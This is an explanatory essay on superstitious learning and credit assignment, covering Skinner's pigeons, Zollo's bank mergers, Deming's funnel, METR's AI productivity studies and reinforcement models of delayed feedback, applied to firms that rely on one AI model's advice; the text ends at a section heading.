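# Superstitious learning and credit assignment when AI shapes many decisions behind one outcome

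## What superstitious learning and credit assignment mean

Superstitious learning is learning that feels convincing but gets the link between action and outcome wrong. For example, a company cuts its advertising, profits rise because a rival has gone bankrupt, and the managers conclude that the advertising was a waste of money. Scholars of organizations took the term from animal psychology. Credit assignment, a term from early artificial intelligence research, is the task of working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later result, good or bad. A learner who assigns credit wrongly without noticing ends up with superstitions.

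One AI model can influence thousands of decisions in organizations that have no contact with each other. An error in the model can affect all of those decisions at once, while each organization sees only its own results.

### The pigeon experiments

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), the psychologist B. F. Skinner described giving hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. He kept the birds at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A timer swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly on how often they occurred. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and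 bodies like pendulums.

Skinner's explanation was accidental reinforcement. The bird happens to be making some movement when the food appears, so it tends to repeat that movement. The repetition makes the next feeding more likely to coincide with the same movement, which strengthens the habit further. After Skinner turned the timer off, one bird made its sideways hop more than 10,000 times before the behaviour faded. He compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

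This explanation has not held up well. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each bird did in every second between feedings. Soon after eating, the birds turned, flapped or wandered about, and these "interim activities" varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval, the birds began a "terminal response" that continued until the food came. In nearly every case, this was pecking at the wall that held the feeder.

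Skinner's account doesn't easily explain how the pecking developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds that received food regardless of their behaviour spent most of their time with their heads in the feeder opening. This was also what they were most often doing when food arrived, so accidental reinforcement should have strengthened it. Instead, they abruptly stopped and began pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that food at predictable times brings out food-related behaviour in advance, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated before they ate, but granted that this did not explain every bird's behaviour.

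A later test counted against both accounts. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed four pigeons every 15 seconds. Within the first two sessions, all four began bobbing, stepping from side to side and bumping along the feeder wall in almost the same way. Chance coincidences should have produced different habits in different birds. The Pavlovian account predicts that the birds would peck the wall, but they did not. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that the rituals were probably parts of the pigeon's ordinary food-seeking behaviour, triggered by frequent feeding.

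Skinner's pigeons are therefore poor evidence that coincidence alone builds habits. The experiment's design is still relevant, though. The reward arrives whatever the learner does, and organizations often face a similar situation, from which people, unlike pigeons, draw explicit conclusions.

### Superstition in organizations

Superstitious learning occurs when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but the learner has the connections between actions and outcomes wrong. This standard definition comes from Levitt and March's (1988) research review, *Organizational Learning*. Their account starts with routines, which they define broadly as the rules, procedures, strategies and shared beliefs by which an organization runs. An organization uses a routine more after it meets a target and less after it misses one. Routines outlast the people who first adopted them, and they pass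 on lessons without the history behind them. A newcomer who inherits the rule "never launch in summer", for example, has no way to check what happened in the summer that prompted it.

Superstitious learning begins when an organization's success or failure stops depending on what it does. When times are very good or targets are low, only an exceptionally bad routine fails, and when times are very bad or targets are high, no routine succeeds. Mood can have the same effect, because people who feel euphoric after a decision read mixed results as good, while people who feel gloomy read them as bad.

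If an organization always succeeds, whatever it happens to do early on is followed by success, so it does more of that and less of everything else. It becomes committed to routines that reflect its arbitrary first steps more than any information about which routines work. An organization that always fails drops one routine after another in search of something better. Its managers feel that they are learning what does not work, but no routine would have worked.

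A simple model of reinforcement makes both cases exact. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, set out the rule in a discussion of learning machines. Suppose a firm chooses between routines A and B, and let *p* be the probability that it picks A. When A succeeds, *p* moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1:

new *p* = *qp* + (1 − *q*), with *q* between 0 and 1.

When B succeeds, *p* moves the same fraction of the way towards 0, so that new *p* = *qp*. Failure moves *p* in the opposite direction in each case.

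If *q* = 0.8, *p* starts at 0.5, and every choice succeeds, one use of A raises *p* to 0.6, a second raises it to 0.68, and five in a row raise it to about 0.84. The average change in *p* at each step is zero, because the increases after A balance the decreases after B. Yet each firm's *p* drifts until it is close to 0 or 1 and then stays there. Among many identical firms, about half end up committed to A and half to B, although the two routines are equally good.

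If every choice fails, using A lowers *p* from 0.5 to 0.4, which makes B more likely. Using B then raises *p* to 0.52. *p* keeps moving around one half, and the firm never settles on either option.

Levitt and March point out that the way an organization sets its targets can produce either case in ordinary years, without a boom or a slump. If the target follows recent performance very closely, the organization lands above or below it almost by chance. If the target moves very slowly, the organization may succeed or fail for years. And if every firm in an industry aims for the industry average, some are likely to stay above it and others below.

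People often cannot tell whether a result was a success. This is called outcome ambiguity, and it is distinct from uncertainty about what caused the result. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, studied it in corporate acquisitions, where the benefits are hard to measure. He argued that managers who cannot judge how their earlier acquisitions went may take the number they have made as a sign of skill. Their confidence then grows faster than their competence, which he called a confidence trap. In a sample of US bank mergers, the current merger performed worse when managers believed their earlier acquisitions had been more successful.

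### Why experience is a poor teacher

Levitt and March argue that better managers who thought more clearly would still face part of this problem, because it lies in the structure of experience. They name three difficulties.

Organizations have too few past cases to learn from, given the complexity of what they are trying to understand, especially when conditions change quickly or the events that matter are rare. A firm may build only one large factory in a decade. It can draw on the experience of other firms, but Levitt and March warn that when the pooled experiences are not independent, organizations tend to overestimate how much evidence supports the lesson, and part of what each one hears from the others repeats what it already believed.

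Experience also becomes repetitive. When an organization learns successfully, it settles into a stable routine and stops running the experiments it would need to learn more. A firm that has bought from one supplier for 15 years knows that supplier well but has almost no idea whether another would have been better.

The third difficulty is complexity. Many causes act at once, including other organizations that are also learning and changing. A price cut that won customers last year may win none this year because competitors have learned to match it. Levitt and March recommend making large changes rather than small ones, making few at a time, and waiting before making more. But a firm that waits to understand one arrangement gathers less information about the alternatives.

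They did not conclude that organizations should stop learning from results. Organizations do learn, and other ways of choosing, such as calculation and bargaining, also go wrong.

### Three things that are easily confused with it

Outcome bias is the mistake of grading a decision by its result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students the case of a 55-year-old man with a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test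 with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect than the original.

The students in the bypass experiment knew the risk of surgery and did not form a false belief about it, but they still let luck affect how they judged the physician. They would have shown superstitious learning if they had also concluded from one death that bypass operations do not work. Baron and Hershey note that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, or when a series of similar decisions can reveal the odds.

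When luck affects performance, an unusually good or bad result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This statistical pattern is called regression to the mean, and people misread it when they invent a cause for the change. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes flight instructors who praised trainees after good landings and scolded them after poor ones. The next landing was usually worse after praise and better after scolding, so the instructors concluded that punishment works better than reward, but the same would have happened if they had said nothing.

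The same pattern complicates research on superstitious learning. Zollo recognized that the bank mergers he studied might show only regression to the mean, since a run of good acquisitions tends to be followed by a more average one. He therefore ran a stricter test of whether the gap between managers' opinion of their record and their current performance widened with experience. It did, which fits growing overconfidence better than regression, though a correlation among mergers cannot show what the managers were thinking.

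A competency trap can arise even when the lesson is true. For example, a company that has used an old software system for ten years might try a better one for a month, then go back because its staff are slower on it. The staff do work faster on the old system, but because they have had ten years of practice with it. In Levitt and March's account, good results with an inferior procedure keep an organization from gaining enough experience with a superior one to make it rewarding to use. More practice with the superior procedure fixes this. In superstitious learning, the organization is wrong about what caused the outcome, and practice with the supposed remedy may only strengthen its mistaken belief.

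### The credit assignment problem

Minsky's 1961 paper also named the underlying problem, credit assignment. A chess program learns at the end of a game whether it has won or lost, but a vast number of internal decisions went into that result. Minsky asked how a learning system could distribute the credit for a win among them. One could give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He wrote that this works only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines built this way can solve only weak problems.

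His example of failure was a machine designed to learn programming. It generated and ran random programs of 64 instructions, and whenever one succeeded, it made each instruction in that program more likely to appear again. It eventually solved some extremely simple problems, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky blamed the way the machine assigned credit. Instructions do useful work in groups, so an instruction that helps in one program may be useless or harmful in another, and rewarding it by itself reinforces the wrong thing. He favoured breaking a task into smaller goals, each with its own signal of success. That requires a reliable way to tell, during the task, whether a smaller goal has been met.

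Researchers have since divided the problem in two. Temporal credit assignment divides credit among the successive steps that led to a delayed result, while structural credit assignment divides it among the deciders or components that acted together to produce one result. In *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment Problems*, Agogino and Tumer illustrate the temporal problem with a checkers player who wins and wonders which moves helped and which hurt. They illustrate the structural problem with robot soccer, where a learning program has to judge what one player contributed to the team's win.

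Agogino and Tumer show that the first form of credit assignment can be turned into the second by treating each situation in which a lone player must choose as a separate decider who makes one choice. The sequence of moves then becomes a team. In practice, however, assigning credit within a sequence requires a history of what happened when, while assigning it within a team requires some idea of how the result would have changed if one member had acted differently.

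The problem has become central to training AI systems themselves. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) calls credit assignment the shared bottleneck in training language models to reason and in training them to act over many steps with tools and web pages. It covers 21 methods for reasoning, 31 for agents or mixed settings, and only 4 for several agents at once. Developers who train such systems can at least repeat the same task thousands of times, which a company trying to learn from its own decisions usually cannot do.

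### Several hundred firms and one model

Suppose several hundred firms ask the same AI model how much they should invest next year. They make different products in different places, and their managers do not know each other. The model gives each firm a reasoned answer that fits its accounts, but the budgets it recommends are on average a few percent lower than the evidence supports. Some managers follow the advice closely, others use it as one opinion among several, and a few ignore it. The results appear three years later, mixed with the effects of demand, competitors' decisions and staff changes.

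Every budget that the model drafted or advised on is an AI-influenced decision, even though a human board signed it. Exposure is how much, if at all, the model influenced a given decision. It was high for the board that copied the recommended figure and zero for the board that never opened the model's answer. The tilt is a shared model bias, which is a systematic lean that one model, or several similar ones, introduces into many separate decisions.

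A firm that followed the advice might be short of capacity in the third year. Its credit assignment problem is then temporal, because the budget was one of many decisions over three years, and structural, because finance, sales and personnel all affected the result. The finance director may decide that the forecast was too cautious, while the head of sales blames prices and the head of personnel blames slow hiring. If each of them revises a sound belief because of an error made elsewhere, the result is mutual confusion, which is the false revision of beliefs when several parties learn from one joint result and none can tell who erred. It may also be unclear whether the firm did badly, if its profits fell short of plan but beat those of its rivals.

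All the difficulties that Levitt and March described are worse here. Each firm sets one such budget a year and waits three years to see the result. If most firms follow the model, few are left to show what larger budgets would have achieved. Many firms may never check their own results, since Levitt and March noted that organizations often ignore how an investment's actual returns compare with the projected ones. Firms that compare their decisions with those of other firms may find that hundreds also chose to cut, and take this as broad independent support for cutting, even though much of it comes from the same model.

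The state of the economy could hide the tilt, since almost any budget would look wise in a boom and every budget would look foolish in a recession. In a boom, the firms might come to trust the model more, for the same reason that the always-successful organization trusts its first routines.

To blame the tilt for one firm's shortage, someone would have to show that the shortage would not have occurred without it, which is the but-for test of causation. That means judging how three years would have gone under a budget the firm never adopted. Engineers who examine an AI agent's recorded steps have an easier task. They can look for the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Unlike the firm, they can sometimes rerun the task from that point.

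An observer who could see several hundred firms' budgets might find a tilt in the average that was too small to notice at any one firm, if they also knew which firms had used the model and what comparable firms did without it. Even then, showing that the model lowered budgets across the whole group would not settle whether it caused the shortage at one particular firm. This leaves open whether anyone, inside a single firm or looking across all of them, could trace a bad result to the tilt.

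## How noisy results teach false lessons

A firm could judge an AI model's advice by comparing the results of decisions it made with the model and without it. But when results are noisy, meaning that they depend on luck as well as on the quality of the decision, a short comparison will often make the worse option look better.

### Ten trials each

Suppose a company has two ways of preparing bids for contracts. Procedure A wins 60 percent of the time and procedure B wins 50 percent. The managers do not know this, so they try each procedure ten times and count the wins. In about 41 percent of such comparisons, B does at least as well as A, winning more contracts in about 25 percent and tying in about 16 percent.

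This figure comes from multiplying the probability of each possible score for A by the probability that B matches or beats it, then adding the products. For example, A wins exactly six contracts 25 percent of the time and B wins six or more 38 percent of the time, which contributes about 9 of the 41 percentage points.

More trials help, but slowly. With 100 trials of each procedure, B still does at least as well as A about 9 percent of the time, and it takes about 140 trials of each to bring this down to 5 percent. A call centre might collect that many results in a day, but a firm that sets one investment budget a year never will, and each of its results takes years to arrive.

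Choosing early can make the mistake permanent. If A happens to score lower and the managers drop it, they will have no new results from A to change their minds.

The risk of learning a false lesson grows with the number of options tested. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of the written instructions for an AI model on ten cases each, and every version has a true success rate of 50 percent. Any one version has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight or more times, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about two in three. The team would probably adopt a version that scored 80 percent or better, then wonder why its success rate fell to about 50 percent.

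### Deming's funnel

An organization can also make its results worse by correcting every error as it appears. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this with a funnel. Someone holds the funnel over a target on a table and drops marbles through it one at a time. Even with perfect aim, the marbles scatter around the target. If the person moves the funnel after each drop to cancel the last miss, the marbles scatter more widely.

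The mathematics is short if the marble can only miss to the left or right. Let *m* be the distance between the funnel's aim and the target, and let *e* be the marble's random roll, which averages zero and has variance *s*². (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The marble stops at *x* = *m* + *e*. After each drop, the person moves the funnel in the opposite direction by a fraction *k* of the miss:

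new *m* = *m* − *kx* = (1 − *k*)*m* − *ke*.

After many drops, the variance of *m* settles at a value *V* that further corrections leave unchanged. Each roll is independent of the aim before it, so *V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + *k*²*s*², which gives *V* = *ks*²/(2 − *k*). The variance of the results is *V* plus the original *s*²:

variance of results = 2*s*²/(2 − *k*).

With no correction (*k* = 0), the variance stays at *s*². Correcting each miss in full (*k* = 1) doubles the variance, correcting half adds a third, and correcting a tenth adds about 5 percent. If *k* reaches 2, the variance grows without limit.

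Suppose a retailer uses an AI model to draft refund offers. The offers are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of $10. After an offer that is $15 too high, a manager rewrites the model's instructions to be stricter. After one that is $12 too low, the manager tells it to be more generous. If each rewrite exactly cancels the last error, the standard deviation rises to about $14. Real instructions are also harder to control than a funnel, because the manager cannot know how much a new sentence will change the offers or which other cases it will affect.

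Most managers would wait for a bad case before rewriting anything. Waiting does not solve the problem if the errors are pure chance, because any change to the setting still makes the results more variable. The rewrites will also seem to work because of regression to the mean, which misled the flight instructors about scolding. And if customers complain about low offers but keep quiet about high ones, every correction raises the offers, so refunds rise although nobody decided to raise them.

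Correction does make sense when the aim is off. If the offers are $5 too low on average, leaving the instructions alone preserves the error. Correcting a tenth of each miss would remove about 65 percent of it in ten steps, though it would also scatter the offers slightly more. The retailer could instead leave the instructions alone while it collects results, then correct once by the average error. The average of 16 offers has a standard deviation of $2.50, so an error of $5 would begin to be distinguishable from noise. Detecting an error of $1 would take about 400 offers.

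### Confidence traps in bank mergers

The retailer can at least recognize a good refund. The banks that Zollo studied faced both outcome ambiguity, which is uncertainty about whether an action succeeded, and causal ambiguity, which is uncertainty about which actions produced a result. Managers must resolve outcome ambiguity first, because they cannot work out why a merger succeeded until they know whether it did. This is difficult because an acquired bank no longer has separate accounts after the merger, so its performance is very hard to track.

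Zollo's confidence trap occurs when confidence outgrows competence. Competence here means understanding why an action leads to a result, and someone can be very good at a task without much of this understanding. Zollo's example is Intel, whose managers were not sure what made their chip factories so productive, so they copied every detail in new factories, down to the colour of the walls. He calls this "humble learning".

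Zollo's example of the opposite is Banc One, an American bank that had converted the computer systems of many banks it had bought. It then acquired a Colorado bank that was already moving to a new system of its own. Banc One tried to carry out both changes at once, and a long period of instability followed. Zollo writes that one explanation is that the bank trusted its established routines too much.

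To test the idea more widely, Zollo surveyed the 250 largest US bank holding companies in 1996. His final sample covered 167 acquisitions made by 29 banks from 1986 to 1995. Managers rated each acquisition from −2 ("many problems") to 2 ("great"), and Zollo measured perceived success as the share of a bank's earlier acquisitions rated 1 or 2. He judged the next acquisition by the buyer's stock return over 36 months, compared with companies of similar size and market-to-book ratio.

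The managers' ratings of their acquisitions had almost no correlation with these returns (0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation). After Zollo controlled for size, location and the quality of the acquired bank, banks whose managers rated their past acquisitions one standard deviation more successful earned about 21 percentage points less over the three years after their next merger (a coefficient of −0.21).

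His full model shows how this relationship varied between banks. It includes the number of previous acquisitions (experience), the number of manuals, checklists and similar tools for handling them (codification), and how much the acquired banks had differed in quality (variety). If each is measured in standard deviations above the average, the coefficient on perceived success becomes:

−0.14 − 0.18 × experience + 0.19 × codification + 0.14 × variety.

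For a bank that was average on all three, perceived success had a coefficient of −0.14. One standard deviation more experience, or roughly ten more acquisitions, made it −0.32. One standard deviation more codification, with average experience, made it 0.05. A bank with more of both had a coefficient of −0.13, so the manuals roughly offset the added experience. Zollo's explanation is that writing a manual forces managers to spell out which actions they think led to which results, while varied experience exposes them to cases that do not fit their theories. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, the 2009 version of the study, reports the same pattern.

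Regression to the mean does not easily explain the negative coefficient. If a bank's earlier mergers had gone well by luck, its next one should fall back towards the average. That would make past success a poor predictor, with a coefficient near zero, but it would not push the next merger below average.

Zollo's other alternative explanation is harder to dismiss. Managers who are unhappy with past mergers may look harder for improvements and then do better. His stricter test, which checks whether the pattern grows with experience, does not rule this out, because a bank with many disappointing mergers also has more mistakes to learn from.

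The study has other weaknesses. Zollo asked managers in 1996 about mergers up to a decade old, so he did not measure how confident they had been when they started the next one. Mergers by the same bank within three years of each other also share part of the same stock return, so the 167 mergers provide less evidence than 167 independent ones would. Finally, a small acquisition hardly affects a large bank's share price, so the near-zero correlation between stock returns and managers' ratings could mean either that the managers misjudged their mergers or that stock returns were a poor measure of how the mergers went.

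### Developers who misjudged their own speed

An experiment with software developers gives stronger evidence that experience can mislead, because it measured both what people believed and what happened. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI systems, described it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

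The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24 percent. After the study, they estimated that it had saved them 20 percent. In fact, they took 19 percent longer on the tasks where they could use AI. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they were not poor judges of their work in general. But each developer did about 15 tasks, each only once, so someone who spent two hours on a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it. METR could estimate the difference because it had assigned the tasks at random.

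METR also found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, the AI code editor most of the developers used. Screen recordings showed that with AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the AI's output. Some said working with AI took less effort. That may be why slower work felt faster, though METR considered the evidence unclear.

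METR measured the slowdown in people who used early-2025 tools and knew large, complicated projects very well, and it warned against extending the result to other settings. The estimate was also imprecise, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2 to 39 percent more time.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February 2026, it reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more (METR, 2026). The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than they had been a year earlier, but it called the data an unreliable signal of how much faster.

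Developers' confidence in AI made it harder to test whether that confidence was justified, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back certain tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part.

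METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, although it doubted that people could answer its questions accurately. It asked separately about speed and value, since people may use AI to quickly finish tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see the public work of only two, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

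METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem of people refusing to work without AI by giving everyone an AI model. Participants had eight hours to speed up the same piece of software, each using one of two randomly assigned models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6. Because everyone did the same task, nobody could hold back the tasks that suited AI best. But because nobody worked without AI, the pilot cannot show how much either model improves on working alone.

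More recent evidence points to large gains in some settings. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes an 11-week METR assessment of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results. It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to what current tools can do, but it still shows how far experienced people can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work.

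### More code, fewer extra releases

People can also draw a false lesson from an accurate measurement if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In the simplest model used by Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, eight times the code yields √8, or about 2.8, times the research output if researchers had spent half their time coding and AI helped with nothing else.

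This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and Kwa estimated that they wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task with it. When he allowed for a similar effect at Anthropic and for AI helping less with important code, his estimate fell to about twice the output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

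In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured what happened to the extra code at each stage between writing it and publishing a finished program. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI at the later date might have been using it privately.

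Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Their commits (saved sets of related changes) rose by 180 percent, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50 percent and the number of software releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Faster coding gives reviewers more work, but they have no more time than before.

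The study was not randomized, so developers who chose to adopt AI may have differed from the others in ways that the matching missed. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues compared the two groups' trends before adoption, which were similar, and ran the same analysis on coding tools that did not use AI.

Demirer said in an MIT Sloan article that developers report doing in minutes what used to take a day. That could be true of the coding and still be a poor guide to how much finished software a company will produce. A manager who judges the tools by commits will see a much larger gain than one who counts releases. This is another case of Zollo's outcome ambiguity, because the two managers would first have to agree on what counts as success.

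The gain looks even smaller when measured by how much people use the apps. Demirer and colleagues examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not grown in any. A larger share of apps failed to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and it was not possible to tell which from the data.

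## How delay breaks the link between a decision and its result

A delayed result can mislead an organization even when luck doesn't affect it. By the time a new factory affects sales, the firm has made hundreds of other decisions, so it faces a problem of temporal credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions caused a later result.

### Learning a route through a labyrinth

Denrell, Fang and Levinthal (2004), in *From T-Mazes to Labyrinths*, modelled how organizations might assign credit to decisions when the reward comes later. In a T-maze, the learner turns left or right and finds out at once whether there is a reward. In a labyrinth, the reward comes only after a series of turns. Earlier models of organizational learning mostly resembled the T-maze, but much of the work in a real organization has no payoff of its own and only prepares for what someone else does next.

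One solution to delayed feedback goes back to a checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described in 1959. A player cannot wait until the end of the game to judge each move, but can reward a move that leads to a position that looks promising. Similarly, an organization can use its own beliefs as feedback until the real result arrives.

Let *Q* be the organization's estimate of how valuable it is to take a certain step in a certain situation. After each step, it revises the estimate:

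new *Q* = (1 − *α*) × old *Q* + *α*(*R* + *γQ*′).

*R* is any immediate payoff from the step, and *Q*′ is the current estimate of the best next step's value. The learning rate, *α*, sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. The discount factor, *γ*, sets how much of the next step's value passes back to the step before it. If *γ* is zero, only steps with an immediate payoff ever gain credit.

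Suppose a firm has to forecast demand, set a budget, build a production line and start selling, in that order, and only selling brings a payoff, worth 1. Every estimate starts at zero. With *α* = 0.2 and *γ* = 0.9, two values that Denrell and colleagues used, the estimates grow as the firm repeats the sequence:

| Completed runs | Forecast | Budget | Production line | Selling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
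| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.036 | 0.360 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.094 | 0.488 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0.163 | 0.590 |
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.261 | 0.562 | 0.893 |
| 20 | 0.429 | 0.643 | 0.838 | 0.988 |
| Eventually | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 | 1 |

In the first run, the firm learns only that selling is worthwhile. In the second, building the line leads to a step the firm now values at 0.2, so building the line receives a credit of 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. The budget receives its first credit in the third run and the forecast in the fourth. If each run took three years and ended before the next began, nine years would pass before the forecast received any credit. The market would also have to stay the same throughout, as Denrell and colleagues assumed in their model.

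The rule was also tested on a much larger problem, which works like a panel of ten switches with 1,024 possible settings, only one of which has a payoff. The simulated organization flips one switch at a time without knowing whether a flip brings it closer to that setting. Its first search took more than 1,000 moves on average, most of them random. After 100 searches, organizations that passed credit back to earlier moves needed about 22 moves, while those that learned only from immediate payoffs still needed about 192.

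Passing credit back one step at a time is slow, so an organization might prefer to credit the whole path as soon as it succeeds. Denrell and colleagues tested this by crediting the last 30 moves instead of one. The organizations improved faster at first but then stalled, and those that credited a single move eventually overtook them. Most of the 30 moves had been aimless wandering, which the organizations turned into a routine because it happened to come before a success. Denrell and colleagues call this learning mostly superstitious. An impatient organization might still choose it, since even a roundabout route is much quicker than a random search.

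### Why staff turnover does so much damage

In this model, each person holds the estimates for the situations they are responsible for, and a replacement starts with estimates of zero. A good step helps only if the next person knows what to do with it. Suppose the sales manager in the four-step firm leaves after 20 runs. In the next run, the estimate for building the production line falls from 0.84 to 0.67. The line is as useful as before, but it now leads to someone whose estimates are all zero. In later runs, the drop spreads back to the estimates for the budget and the forecast.

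When organizations credited one move at a time, any turnover made them slower. Replacing people who worked close to the solution did the most damage, because most searches passed through their hands. James March had found in an earlier model that some turnover helps by bringing in new ideas. But in his model each person's knowledge added separately to the organization's performance, so one newcomer's ignorance did little harm.

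Denrell and colleagues found one case where turnover helped. Organizations that credited the last 50 moves had become stuck in inefficient routines. A single replacement of about a tenth of their members raised the search time above 300 moves, roughly ten times what it had been. But much later, these organizations were a few moves faster than those that had kept everyone.

People may learn in a similar way. Fang (2012), in *Organizational Learning as Credit Assignment*, combined simulations with two experiments with people. In Fang's model, organizations gradually recognize the stepping stones to a goal and so need fewer steps to reach it. The model fitted familiar patterns in how performance improves with experience, how the speed of learning varies and how organizations adapt to new environments. Other ways of learning might produce similar patterns, so the fit is only moderate evidence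 for Fang's model.

### When one good clue makes the search longer

Denrell and colleagues argued that even fragments of knowledge are very valuable. They used the economist Herbert Simon's example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. There are far too many combinations to try them all, but if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a burglar needs only about 500 tries.

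Advice from an AI model may not work like the clicks. *Learning in Temporally Complex Problems*, a later simulation study, uses a similar puzzle with only six switches and adds clues, each of which names a correct next move for one setting of the switches. After 99 practice searches, agents without clues needed about 6.6 moves to reach the goal, while agents with a single accurate clue needed about 200. Agents with clues did better than those without only when they had 24 or more, and with a clue for every setting they needed about three moves.

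The update rule explains the detour. In the study, agents value following a clue at 1, as much as reaching the goal itself. Suppose an agent follows a clue four moves from the goal. It is then three moves away, and the next correct move is worth at most 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 under the update rule, while going back to the clue is worth 0.9. The agent therefore tends to turn back and follow the same good advice again.

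This result depends on the agents never learning that the clue is worth less than the goal. When the researchers set the clue's value at a quarter of the reward, the penalty disappeared. A real firm would probably notice that it was going in circles, but it could make a milder version of the mistake by rewarding managers for following the AI model's advice rather than for the results. The researchers suggest letting people gain some experience before they rely on outside guidance. They also found that clues near the goal did less harm than distant ones, which depend on many later decisions going right.

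Extra clues, which helped agents when accurate, slowed them down when inaccurate. When each clue had only a 60 percent chance of being right, agents with a clue for every setting needed about 12 moves, roughly twice as many as agents with none.

### The pull of an early payoff

Denrell and colleagues left misleading early payoffs out of their model, but one can be added to the four-step chain. Suppose the firm can instead take a shortcut that yields 0.1 immediately and nothing later. The first step of the slow route is eventually worth 0.729, more than seven times as much. Yet if the firm tries both equally often, the shortcut has the higher estimate for the first ten runs of each. A firm that always chose the option with the higher estimate would prefer the shortcut after one run of each and might never try the slow route again.

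Rahmandad (2008), in *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, simulated organizations that choose among three actions in every period. The best strategy earns nothing for several periods and then a payoff of 1. To judge an action, an organization must consider its recent actions, and each extra period of delay triples the number of recent histories it must tell apart. Each extra period multiplied the time the organizations took to settle on a strategy by about 2.6, so six extra periods multiplied that time by more than 300.

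Many organizations also gave up on the best strategy because its early steps seemed worthless. In ten randomly chosen simulations with a delay of four periods, Rahmandad found that all ten organizations had settled into a repeating cycle of actions, but only one had settled into the best cycle. When the payoffs changed halfway through another set of simulations, the organizations kept judging their options by their old beliefs. Making them as willing to experiment as new organizations barely improved their results.

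Longer experimentation helped. When organizations with a four-period delay tried actions at random for the first 60 percent of a 4,000-period simulation, 96 percent found the best strategy. But that is 2,400 periods, and no firm could experiment for that long if each period were an annual budget cycle.

Better reasoning may not be enough either. In Rahmandad's thesis, *Three essays on modeling dynamic organizational processes*, four learning methods of differing sophistication divided resources between activities, and all of them learned significantly less well when their estimates of the delays were wrong. By the same logic, a board that judges a three-year investment after one year will probably misjudge it, however carefully it studies the figures.

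### People running a simulated firm

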